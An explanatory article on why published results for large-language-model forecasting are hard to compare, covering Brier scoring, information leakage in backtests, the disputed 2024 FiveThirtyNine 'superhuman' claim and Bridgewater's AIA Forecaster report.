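# Why published results on forecasting with large language models are hard to compare

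## What goes into a published forecasting score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can put a probability on a future event, for example a 30% chance that a government calls an election before June. In tests published in 2022 on Autocast, the first large dataset for this task, language models performed far worse than human experts. Two years later, Danny Halawi and colleagues reported that a system built on GPT-4 with news search approached the accuracy of a human crowd. Universities and companies now publish many such results, usually as a single score averaged over hundreds of questions.

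A published forecasting score depends on more than the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecasting task by the question, including the rule for settling it, and by the information available before the forecast is made. Two papers can use the same model but differ in both the question and the available information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that information from after the forecast date leaks into many evaluations, and that even a score without such leaks may be a poor guide to forecasting outside the test.

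### One question, step by step

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes how a forecasting system worked through a question from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on the website Metaculus: "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January, and it was unclear whether an online atlas would adopt the new name.

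A *forecasting question* is a question about a future event with written rules for deciding the answer. These rules can differ from the question's headline. The GitHub user enjeeneer (2026) posted the tournament's 113 questions with their rules and outcomes. In one of them, the headline is about whether the US Centers for Disease Control will raise its travel notice for Colombia to "above level 3", but the rules require only a level above 2. A level 3 notice would have meant Yes by the rules and No by the headline, so a model given only the headline is forecasting a different event.

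Each question also has a *forecast date*, and the model must answer using only information available by that date. The forecast dates in this tournament run from April 22 to June 15, 2025. Murphy's system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a *stated cutoff* of January 2025. This is the date the developer gives as the end of the model's training knowledge. A model trained on data from after July could have recalled what happened.

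The *retrieval system* supplies evidence to the model. It consists of the search provider, the queries, the filters, the ranking and the software that extracts text from pages. Murphy used the search engine Brave with a *date filter*, a setting meant to return only pages published before a given date. A second language model then read the results and discarded any that seemed to contain information from after that date.

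In one run on the atlas question, the estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after a first search suggested that renaming attempts usually fail. It rose to 65% when the system found the executive order and the new label on Google Maps, and stayed there through several inconclusive searches. At the last step, the model gave weight to an earlier finding, that WorldAtlas uses static map images somebody has to edit by hand, and submitted 28%.

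That run also shows why outsiders need the evidence as well as the forecast. A date filter cannot cover pages that the system fetches by address, so Murphy blocked addresses likely to contain an answer. But the published trace lists a lookup on worldatlas.com, the site whose maps are used to resolve the question. Only the saved text would show what the lookup returned and whether any of it was published after the forecast date.

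Language models give different answers on different runs. Murphy ran the system five times, and the mean forecast was 57%. Another way to combine runs is to average the logits, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert the result back into a probability, which keeps confident forecasts further from 50%. The choice of method matters when a run fails. If four runs give 95% and the fifth times out, so that the software enters 50%, the mean drops to 86%, while the logit average drops only to 91%.

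Failures to submit a forecast can make a comparison unusable. In an earlier experiment with the model Kimi K2.5, one version of Murphy's system submitted a forecast on market questions only 6% of the time and another version 82%. When the first version failed to submit, the failure counted as a forecast of 50%, while the second version kept its latest intermediate estimate. Murphy left the results out because they mixed forecast quality with recovery from failed submissions.

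Many systems then adjust the combined probability. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Platt scaling, a common correction, computes

*p*′ = σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b*),

where σ turns a logit back into a probability and the researcher picks *a* and *b* to fit known outcomes. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. The fitting questions ought to be separate from the scored ones. Murphy warns that some of the paper's calibrated results may be optimistic, because the same underlying question could appear on both sides with different dates.

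The last step before scoring is *resolution*, which means settling a question once its outcome is known. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so the answer was No. Resolution can also introduce errors. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when software settles questions by searching the web, as well as disputed rulings on the betting site Polymarket.

### The Brier score

Most of this literature reports the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast probability and outcome:

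Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability given to Yes on question *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The averaged atlas forecast of 57% therefore scored about 0.32, worse than a forecast of 50% would have, while the sceptical run scored 0.08. Averaging still helped somewhat, since the five runs' individual scores average about 0.36. Murphy gives a short proof that the mean forecast can never score worse than the average of the runs' scores, though it can easily score worse than the best run.

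The Brier score is a *proper* score, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting an honest probability. If the forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is zero when forecasters report what they believe (*p* = *q*). Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 90% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, doesn't reward reporting one's true belief in this way, because forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same.

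Calibration alone is a poor guide too. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. That forecaster's calibration looks worse, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the informed forecaster, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

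Forecasters get the best average score by reporting their honest probabilities, but they may not win a contest that way. In another toy example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin decides whether every event in a test has a two-thirds chance or a one-third chance, so the honest forecast is always 50%. A gambler who always says two-thirds expects a Brier score of 0.22 if the coin falls the right way and 0.33 if it doesn't, while the honest forecaster expects 0.25. If a second gambler always says one-third, the honest forecaster can expect to come second whichever way the coin falls. Real questions also depend on shared unknowns, such as who wins a presidential election, so the top entry among many may have won through a lucky bet.

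### Why equal scores can mean different things

The term *q*(1 − *q*) in the formula above remains even for a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A question set made up mostly of unlikely events therefore produces low scores whoever does the forecasting.

Market prices show how large the effect can be. The *market price* is the probability implied by a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Murphy's test had 200 market questions, about 12% of which resolved Yes, and the market price scored about 0.034 on them. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) built a set that excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%, and the opening prices scored 0.215 on that set. The second score is about six times worse, but this doesn't mean that the traders were less skilled.

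Easy questions also hide some kinds of skill. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the 5% chance for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses scores about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better.

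A sensible minimum is to report each score beside the score a forecaster would get by always predicting the base rate, the share of questions that resolve Yes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this. Comparing systems on the same questions helps more. Across 12 configurations of Murphy's system, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, while differences between configurations accounted for 2.7%.

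The name "Brier score" can refer to different formulas. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses a version for questions with several possible answers, which adds up the squared errors over all of them. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over *K* answers then scores 1 − 1/*K*. With two answers that is 0.5, twice the 0.25 it would score under the usual yes-or-no version, which counts the squared error on only one answer.

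### Live evaluation and backtests

In a *live evaluation*, researchers record forecasts before the outcome is known, then wait for it. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, because no web page or model can contain an outcome that has not happened. But the wait can last months or years, and by then newer models may have replaced the ones under test. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) add in *OracleProto* that a live question is hard to reuse. Once it resolves, later models may know the answer and the web has changed, so a better score in the next round may reflect different questions or better search results.

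In a *backtest*, a model forecasts an event that has already resolved, with later information meant to be hidden from it. Murphy's atlas forecast was a backtest. Results arrive within hours, and researchers can try many versions of a system on the same questions. But few questions are available for the newest models, because each must resolve between the model's cutoff and the present. This short window also favours events only weeks or months ahead.

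The larger danger is *leakage*, where information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. The model may have learned the outcome in training. A search may return an old page that contains newer text, or today's ranking may favour pages that became important only because of later events. The choice of question can also leak information, because the fact that a question has already resolved may reveal the answer.

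The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 picks the question for a backtest because it has resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was No. A model can infer this from the date of the test, without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another dataset, PROPHET, were trivial for the same reason. They propose keeping only questions for which either answer could have been verified by the time of the test.

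Questions written from news reports after the event have a related flaw, since news mostly covers things that happened. One such dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so Yes is a good guess. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset, and it answered over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly without being given any documents.

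It is less clear how much these flaws inflated the published results. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing the flaws would lower any particular reported result, and some flaws may help all systems equally and leave their ranking unchanged. They argue that readers often cannot tell whether a result is inflated.

Some designs combine the two approaches. Tao and colleagues save search results while questions are still open and replay them to models after the questions resolve. As *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) notes, a real question resolves only once, which limits every design. One No is not enough to tell whether 57% was a bad forecast of the atlas's behaviour or a fair one that turned out badly.

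### Three meanings of reproducibility

When authors call a result reproducible, they may mean that others can recompute the score, rerun the system, or compare the system fairly with another. Each of these requires different information.

Recomputing a score requires the saved forecasts, the outcomes and the exact scoring rule, including how it treats missing forecasts and how it weights questions, which is easy to overlook. Murphy's main test has 200 outcomes from market questions and 591 from questions about data series such as stock prices and temperatures, but the overall score gives the two groups equal weight. Averaging all 791 outcomes together would give a different score. Recomputation doesn't require access to the model. It catches arithmetic errors and selective reporting, but it does not detect leaked answers.

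Rerunning the system requires much more information. Ma and colleagues list what defines a run in their framework: the questions, the model and its cutoff, the gap between forecast date and resolution, the limits on steps and searches, the prompt template, and the rules for reading and scoring answers. They also record the sampling settings and the instructions given to the leakage filter. These details, together with the saved evidence and forecasts, make up a *run record*, the stored account of one evaluation. Without the saved evidence, a rerun sends the same queries to a search engine that may now return different pages. Even with the evidence, the model's answers vary from run to run, so a rerun should produce a similar score, not an identical one.

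Two systems can be compared fairly only if they forecast the same questions on the same dates and each model's cutoff is no later than those dates. The other requirements depend on the claim. To show that one *model* forecasts better, researchers must give both models the same evidence, which is why Tao and colleagues change one component at a time. To show that one *complete system* forecasts better, they can let each system use its own search, though the winner may simply have found better pages. This comparison can include a private system that outsiders cannot rerun, provided it submitted its forecasts on time. Even fully documented systems may be impossible to compare if they answered different questions.

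### With and without the market price

A model that sees the market price starts from an estimate that many traders have already worked out and has to decide whether to depart from it and by how much, while a model without the price must find evidence and turn it into a probability. Copying the price is often hard to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) revisits an earlier benchmark in which the best language model, with the price in its prompt, scored 0.109. The price alone scored 0.096 on the same questions, so the model would have done better by copying it. Murphy's system also saw the price on market questions and scored about 0.026 against the price's 0.034, but the difference was not statistically significant in a test on the same 200 questions.

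Even if the prompt leaves out the market price, a search may find it. Tao and colleagues hid any search result that showed the question's own price, and the AIA Forecaster team blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. Paleka and colleagues suggest that ambitious benchmarks instead show every system the price and measure how much each improves on it. That would be a good test of whether a model can add anything to the market's forecast, but it would reveal less about how the model performs where no market exists, the concern raised in *AIA Forecaster*.

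When a market price serves as the human baseline, its date also matters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tests models without search against the play-money market Manifold, whose closing prices reflect news up to the moment of resolution. The study adds a second baseline, the last price before each model's training cutoff, so that the traders and the model have information up to about the same date.

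## The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting and the attempt to reproduce it

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, announced a forecasting bot that it called superhuman. Within days, outsiders had read the bot's code, questioned its date filter and rerun it on new questions, on which it did much worse than the human crowd.

The scores from the 2024 episode don't describe current models. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that newer models "ostensibly" beat the crowd on 464 Metaculus questions but still trailed expert forecasters. By mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI systems only slightly behind the top professionals and predicted parity in about six months. The 2024 dispute remains a good example of how much outsiders can and can't check when they have the code.

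### The system that approached the crowd

Seven months before the announcement, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had made a more modest claim for a more elaborate system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They gathered 48,754 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. After removing vague questions and those with few forecasts or little trading, they had 5,516 yes/no questions.

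All 914 test questions opened on or after June 1, 2023, and the questions used for tuning had all resolved before then. In a forum summary, also titled *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, the team gave the models' stated cutoffs as April 2023 for the newer GPT-4 model and September 2021 for GPT-3.5. The first test questions therefore opened only about a month after the later cutoff.

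Each question had up to five forecast dates, most of them soon after it opened. For a question open for 70 days, which is about the average, the team's formula gives roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The team spaced the dates using the planned closing date and dropped any that fell after the question resolved. Using the actual resolution date would have leaked information, because a question like "Will this happen by December?" usually resolves early only if the answer is Yes.

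On each date, a language model wrote search queries about the question and about smaller questions within it. The system sent these to the news services NewsCatcher and Google News. GPT-3.5 rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, discarded the irrelevant ones and summarised the rest. The system then gave the 15 most relevant summaries to GPT-4, using three different prompts, and to a version of GPT-4 that the team had trained further on 6,000 earlier outputs. The team had chosen those outputs because they were more accurate than the crowd's forecasts but within 15 percentage points of them. The system sampled three forecasts from each model and combined all six with a trimmed mean, which limits the effect of outliers.

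The system's Brier score was 0.179, while the crowd, meaning the combined forecast of each site's users, scored 0.149. GPT-4 with neither search nor extra training scored 0.206. Adding search lowered the score to 0.186, and the extra training lowered it to 0.179. Most of the improvement therefore came from the news articles, so it is important that they contained nothing written after the forecast date.

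The abstract also reports that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". The team had looked for such settings on a separate validation set, where the system scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246 when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%. On the test questions, the system's lead under this condition nearly disappeared (0.238 against 0.240). The team then added two conditions, an early forecast date and at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of forecasts that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. This is a narrow win, and both scores are only slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

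Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, improved the crowd's overall score from 0.149 to 0.146. This small gain suggests that the system's forecasts contained some information that the crowd's did not.

### Test questions that gave away their answers

Halawi and colleagues released their dataset, and Chen Yueh-Han, a co-author, posted the raw questions on Hugging Face as *forecasting_raw*, under a licence that allows reuse. This let outsiders examine the questions. Paleka and colleagues did so and found that early resolution gave away the answer to at least 3.8% of them.

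One question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The test set ends in January 2024, and the question could only have resolved Yes by then. The team had avoided this kind of leak when it chose forecast dates but missed it when it chose questions.

If 3.8% of the test questions, about 35, revealed their answers and the system scored a perfect zero on all of them, its score on the rest would be about 0.186, compared with 0.179 overall. That would widen the gap to the crowd without changing the paper's main conclusion. The true share could be higher than 3.8%, but nothing shows that the system used the shortcut. To use it deliberately, the system would have had to infer that it was answering old questions in a test. But the extra training might have taught it the same habit indirectly, since the training questions had also all resolved by a fixed date.

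### FiveThirtyNine

The Center for AI Safety named its bot FiveThirtyNine, a play on the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. The statistician Nate Silver had recently guessed that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied that it already existed. A four-page technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, accompanied the announcement.

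The bot was much simpler than Halawi and colleagues' system and used GPT-4o with no extra training. Its prompt instructed the model to act as an AI "that is superhuman at forecasting" and to write search queries. The model then summarised the facts it found, listed and weighed reasons for and against the event, and corrected for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories. It then wrote a tentative probability, checked it and gave a final answer.

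The backtest used 177 Metaculus questions about events after October 2023, GPT-4o's stated cutoff. The bot reached 87.7% accuracy, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd reached 87.0%. The announcement didn't define accuracy. If it means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, the difference is about one question. In the LessWrong discussion, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one reader guessed that it meant the average probability given to the correct answer.

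The evidence therefore supported a tie with the crowd. Phan and colleagues argued that a tie was enough to call the bot superhuman, because crowds of experienced forecasters mostly outperform individuals. They added that they were not claiming superiority in every respect, and compared the bot to image classifiers that people call superhuman despite known blind spots. This use of the word is defensible, but many readers would expect a superhuman forecaster to beat the crowd.

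The human baseline also caused confusion. The technical report included the sentence "For each question, we sample 5 forecasts" and then stated that all metrics were averages over these. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, took this to mean five human forecasters per question, which would have made the baseline an average individual. It more likely means that the team ran the bot five times.

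### The date filter

Phan and colleagues wrote that they had restricted the bot to articles published before a certain date. One of their test questions asked whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. A commenter in *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. The first result was dated August 2022, but its text included updates from April 19, 2024. The date in the page's code was also 2022, so a program that filtered by that date would have included the article.

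The commenter first concluded from the bot's source code that it did nothing about updated articles. A comment on Manifold prompted the commenter to reread the code and correct this, since the program did check for tags showing when a page last changed, though such tags may be unreliable. Paleka and colleagues also describe a filter that discarded articles obviously containing later information.

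They point out that such a filter can itself make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. Suppose a journalist argued in a March article that an attack was unlikely, and the publisher added in April that the attack had happened. The filter removes the whole article, including the March argument that would have misled a forecaster at the time. The bot then sees fewer misleading articles than a human forecaster did.

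These findings show how later information could have reached the bot, but not how often it did on the 177 questions or how much it raised the score.

### Halawi's rerun

Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier paper, ran FiveThirtyNine's code on a new set of 324 questions, all opened after November 2023. *AI forecasting bots incoming* quotes his result, a Brier score of 0.195 for the bot and 0.141 for the crowd. The bot's score was about midway between the crowd's and the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

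Halawi's explanation began with the cutoff. GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, an event covered by a question in the Metaculus dataset. This example is weaker than it looks, because a cutoff of "October 2023" could include late October. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) gave a stronger one, reporting that commenters had found the model apparently had information about an earthquake in November. Paleka and colleagues later got a version of GPT-4o to give the date of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping by telling it that its cutoff was November. They caution that the date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October.

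If the model's training data did include events from November, this would have helped it on test questions that resolved by then. Halawi's later questions removed that advantage, but they would not have removed leaks through search, because the rerun used the same search code. Large leaks should therefore have helped the bot in the rerun too, yet it still clearly lost.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the announcement reported accuracy and Halawi reported Brier scores. A cautious bot could match the crowd's accuracy and still have a much worse Brier score on the same questions. If an event happens after the crowd said 95% and the bot said 65%, both forecasts count as correct for accuracy, but the crowd's Brier score is 0.0025 and the bot's is 0.1225. Halawi and colleagues had seen this pattern in their own system. On validation questions where the crowd was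 nearly certain, the system's accuracy was 7% higher than the crowd's, but its Brier score was worse by 0.04.

The rerun also needed checking. It was a single experiment by a competing system's author, reported in a short series of Twitter posts, and one LessWrong reader wanted somebody else to review the method or repeat the experiment before trusting it. Still, it was the only test of the bot against a crowd on fresh questions, and its result was clear evidence against the claim.

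### The authors' reply

Members of the team answered critics in the comments on a Manifold market about whether the claim had serious flaws. One co-author said the team had screened for leaks more rigorously than the critics assumed. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, defended the word "superhuman". Neither reply explained why the bot lost to the crowd on Halawi's questions.

The team had also put the bot online, so anyone could check whether its forecasts were consistent with each other. A LessWrong reader asked for the probability that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. A later deadline includes every earlier one, so the probability should never fall. In a test reported on Astral Codex Ten, the bot gave a 35% chance that Próspera, a small private city in Honduras, would have 1,000 residents in 2027, and the same chance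 that it would have 100,000 in 2028.

Such tests can be run without knowing outcomes, and leakage can't affect them. But readers chose these questions to get the bot to make mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of its average performance on ordinary questions.

### The review of four papers

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, examined FiveThirtyNine alongside three other papers in a LessWrong post titled *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting*, which Astral Codex Ten summarised that month. The reviewers disclosed a conflict of interest, because much of their own work would be obsolete if a simple prompt could forecast at a superhuman level. They also set a stricter standard than Phan and colleagues, defining a superhuman forecaster as one that consistently beats the crowd on a large random sample of questions from a good forecasting site.

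They considered Halawi and colleagues' paper by far the best of the four and objected mainly to its wording. The paper treats a Brier difference of 0.02 as a large margin when a model beats the 50% baseline, but describes a system that trails the crowd by 0.03 as near human level.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, took the median forecast of 12 language models and reported that it matched a human crowd. Nine of the 12 had no internet access. The larger problem was that its test for a match treated two groups as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. On Halawi and colleagues' questions, GPT-4 without any search trailed the crowd by about 0.06, which is within that margin.

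The third paper, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* by Elvis Hsieh and colleagues, compared a system's forecasts with Manifold prices from April 15, 2024, on questions that resolved within two weeks. The reviewers suspected that many of these markets had few traders, which would make them easy to beat. The system made its forecasts at an unspecified later date and relied on Google's date filter to hide what had happened since April 15. In a sample of its reasoning, the reviewers found that the system had invented the historical frequencies behind its forecast.

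On FiveThirtyNine, the reviewers repeated the concerns about leakage and Halawi's rerun. The bot beat the crowd only after the team adjusted the bot's raw probabilities, so the reviewers also asked whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted the same way.

The review also needed corrections. The reviewers first wrote that the human baseline in the FiveThirtyNine test was an average of five random forecasters, the same misreading that appeared on the EA Forum. They withdrew this claim on September 12.

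### What the code could not settle

With the code, outsiders could see how the bot handled dates, correct an early misreading of the code and test the bot on questions its authors had not chosen. But a new run cannot show which articles the bot read in the original test. Checking that test would require the 177 questions with the saved articles and forecasts, which none of the critics reported having. With these, someone could have removed the questions GPT-4o might have memorized, checked the articles for leaks and computed both Brier scores on the remaining questions.

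A live evaluation would have avoided the problem. In the LessWrong thread, a member of the Metaculus team invited Hendrycks to enter a bot in the site's forecasting tournament and offered to pay for its use of the model. A later update in *AI forecasting bots incoming* reported that human teams were still beating the bots on live Metaculus questions in early 2025. That is evidence against the general claim that bots had overtaken people by then, but it doesn't show how much of FiveThirtyNine's original score came from leaked information.

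## AIA Forecaster: an expert-level result from unnamed search providers

FiveThirtyNine was released with code but without the articles and forecasts from its test. A year later, in November 2025, the investment firm Bridgewater Associates published *AIA Forecaster*, a much more careful study of its own system, but released no code. The report runs to more than 40 pages and tests most parts of the system separately. The report describes itself as the first work that "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale". But it leaves out the names of the search providers, the individual forecasts and one of its two main question sets, so outsiders can verify little of this.

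Bridgewater has a commercial interest in the result. Its *AIA Labs*, which built the system, says on its web page that its AI manages billions of dollars. This gives the firm a reason to advertise the forecaster and to keep parts of it secret.

The claim is less surprising today than when it was made. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Whether this system had already done so a year earlier still depends on differences of a few thousandths in the Brier score.

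### From ten searches to one probability

Ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, work independently on each question. Each copy writes a search query, reads the results and decides what to look up next, until it is ready to give a probability. The report calls this *agentic* search. One copy may miss a key article or start from the wrong historical frequency, and averaging the forecasts reduces such errors. On a set of 498 questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140.

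A supervisor agent then reviews the ten forecasts. In an earlier design, a language model read all ten and gave a final answer. This scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because the model overweighted outliers. The supervisor in the final design looks for points where the forecasts disagree, such as how often similar events have happened, and runs its own searches to settle them. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The system adopts the new forecast only when that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average. This version scored 0.1125.

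The last step is Platt scaling, the correction introduced earlier, with *a* fixed at √3 (about 1.73) and *b* at zero. It raises the odds of the event to the power 1.73, so 70% becomes 81%, 30% becomes 19% and 50% is unchanged. The team says it uses this step because language models hedge. For example, when asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later, o3 arrived at 98% and then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unlikely surprises.

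The correction helps only if the original forecasts are usually on the right side of 50%. Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% lowers its Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.04 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. On the 498 questions, the correction lowered the Brier score of the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

Platt scaling has had mixed results in other systems. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that it improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016 on average. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Bridgewater group, it made a GPT-5.1-based forecaster's score 1.68% worse. The effect may depend on how the underlying model hedges.

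It is also unclear how much the supervisor contributes. The report gives 0.1076 both for the complete system and for Platt scaling applied to the plain average, which would mean that the supervisor adds nothing once the forecasts are scaled. On the report's second question set, a version without the supervisor scored 0.1242, and the complete system scored slightly worse, at 0.1258. Random variation between runs could explain the difference, which anyone with the saved forecasts could check.

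### The main results

Most of the tests use ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws questions from forecasting sites and from data series such as stock prices. The human baseline for each question is the median forecast of about eight *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The second question set, Bridgewater's own MarketLiquid, uses market prices as the baseline.

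| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Baseline | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 | 0.15 |
| ForecastBench, later snapshot, 602 questions | 0.1099 | Superforecasters, 0.1152 | 0.09 |
| ForecastBench, 76 market questions | 0.0753 | Superforecasters, 0.0740 | 0.43 |
| MarketLiquid, 1,610 questions | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 | 0.06 |

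A *p*-value of 0.15 means that, if the two forecasters were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The report therefore describes the system, fairly, as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. This does not establish that the two are equal, since a real difference in either direction could be too small to detect with 498 questions. The test also ignores variation between runs of the language models. The system's deficit to the market on MarketLiquid isn't significant at the usual 5% threshold either, though it comes close.

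Without Platt scaling, the system would have scored 0.1125, slightly behind the superforecasters. Scaling also put FiveThirtyNine ahead of the crowd. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it improved that bot's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, while the crowd scored 0.0952. FutureSearch's reviewers had asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been scaled too. Bridgewater's team checked this for its own system by scaling the superforecasters' forecasts with the value of *a* that suited them best, and the system stayed ahead.

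More seriously, the team used the same 498 questions for development and for the headline result. It compared ways of averaging, three supervisors and four statistical corrections on those questions, then reported the chosen design's score. Choosing a design this way usually makes its score somewhat better than it would be on new questions. The team limited the problem by taking √3 from an earlier theoretical paper instead of fitting it to the test questions. When it fitted the correction on Halawi and colleagues' older questions, the score was 0.1104, and most of the lead over the superforecasters disappeared.

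### MarketLiquid

The team built MarketLiquid because it considered many ForecastBench questions, such as those on chess ratings, irrelevant to policymakers and executives. MarketLiquid covers politics, economics and technology and leaves out sports and weather. It contains 322 markets that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025. The team excluded markets that were open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. A language model rewrote each market's title and rules as a single yes/no question.

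Each market supplies five forecast dates, which makes 1,610 questions. For a market open longer than three months, the dates fall 1, 7, 30, 60 and 90 days before it resolved. The five questions from one market share an outcome, so they are not independent evidence. The report describes its significance test as resampling individual questions and mentions no grouping by market. If the test ignored the grouping, the gap between the system and the market is less certain than the *p*-value of 0.06 suggests.

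Early resolution may also reveal some answers, as it did in Halawi and colleagues' data. A market on whether something would happen by December 2025 could enter the set only if it had resolved by May 23, most likely as Yes. Readers could easily count the affected markets from a list of the markets and their planned closing dates, but the report doesn't include one. It also doesn't name the platform, describing it only as a popular public prediction market.

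### The live test

The team ran the system every night from August 15 to 21, 2025, on 250 open markets chosen with the same filters as MarketLiquid. The system had no access to market prices.

On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. The team states that 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than always forecasting 50%. The result depends heavily on search, although the gap may be unusually large here because markets that close within days often depend on very recent news.

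For the 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, the team measured the average squared difference from the market price, which was 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without. The square root of 0.0522 is about 0.23, so the forecasts made with search typically differed from the price by about 23 percentage points. The squared difference doesn't measure whether the forecasts or the prices were more accurate.

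The live test is good evidence against the idea that the system's skill comes mainly from leaks. If leaks had inflated the backtests, the system should have done worse against the market once they were gone. Instead, it did slightly better than the market in the live test after trailing it on MarketLiquid. But no superforecasters took part, so the test can't confirm that the system matches experts. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that no claim of parity with superforecasters had yet ruled out leakage or statistical noise, though it adds that Bridgewater's report had made the best attempt.

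### What the market price adds

The report includes one of the clearest measurements of how giving a model the market price affects its forecasts. On the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets, the team ran the system with and without search, and with and without the price.

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agentic search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

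The price alone scored 0.096, so here too the model without search would have done better by copying it. With search, the system scored better than the price even when it wasn't given the price. Showing the price closed about 42% of the gap between no search and agentic search, which may explain why some earlier studies that put the price in the prompt found that search made little difference.

Many forecasters on ForecastBench do not improve on the market price they are shown. Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, noted in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it.

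The score of 0.0753 in the table of main results matches the version of Bridgewater's system that saw the market price. On these 76 questions, the mix of system forecast and market price that best predicted the outcomes gave the system 87% of the weight. The report concludes that the price adds no further information, but there was little left for it to add if the system's forecasts already took it into account.

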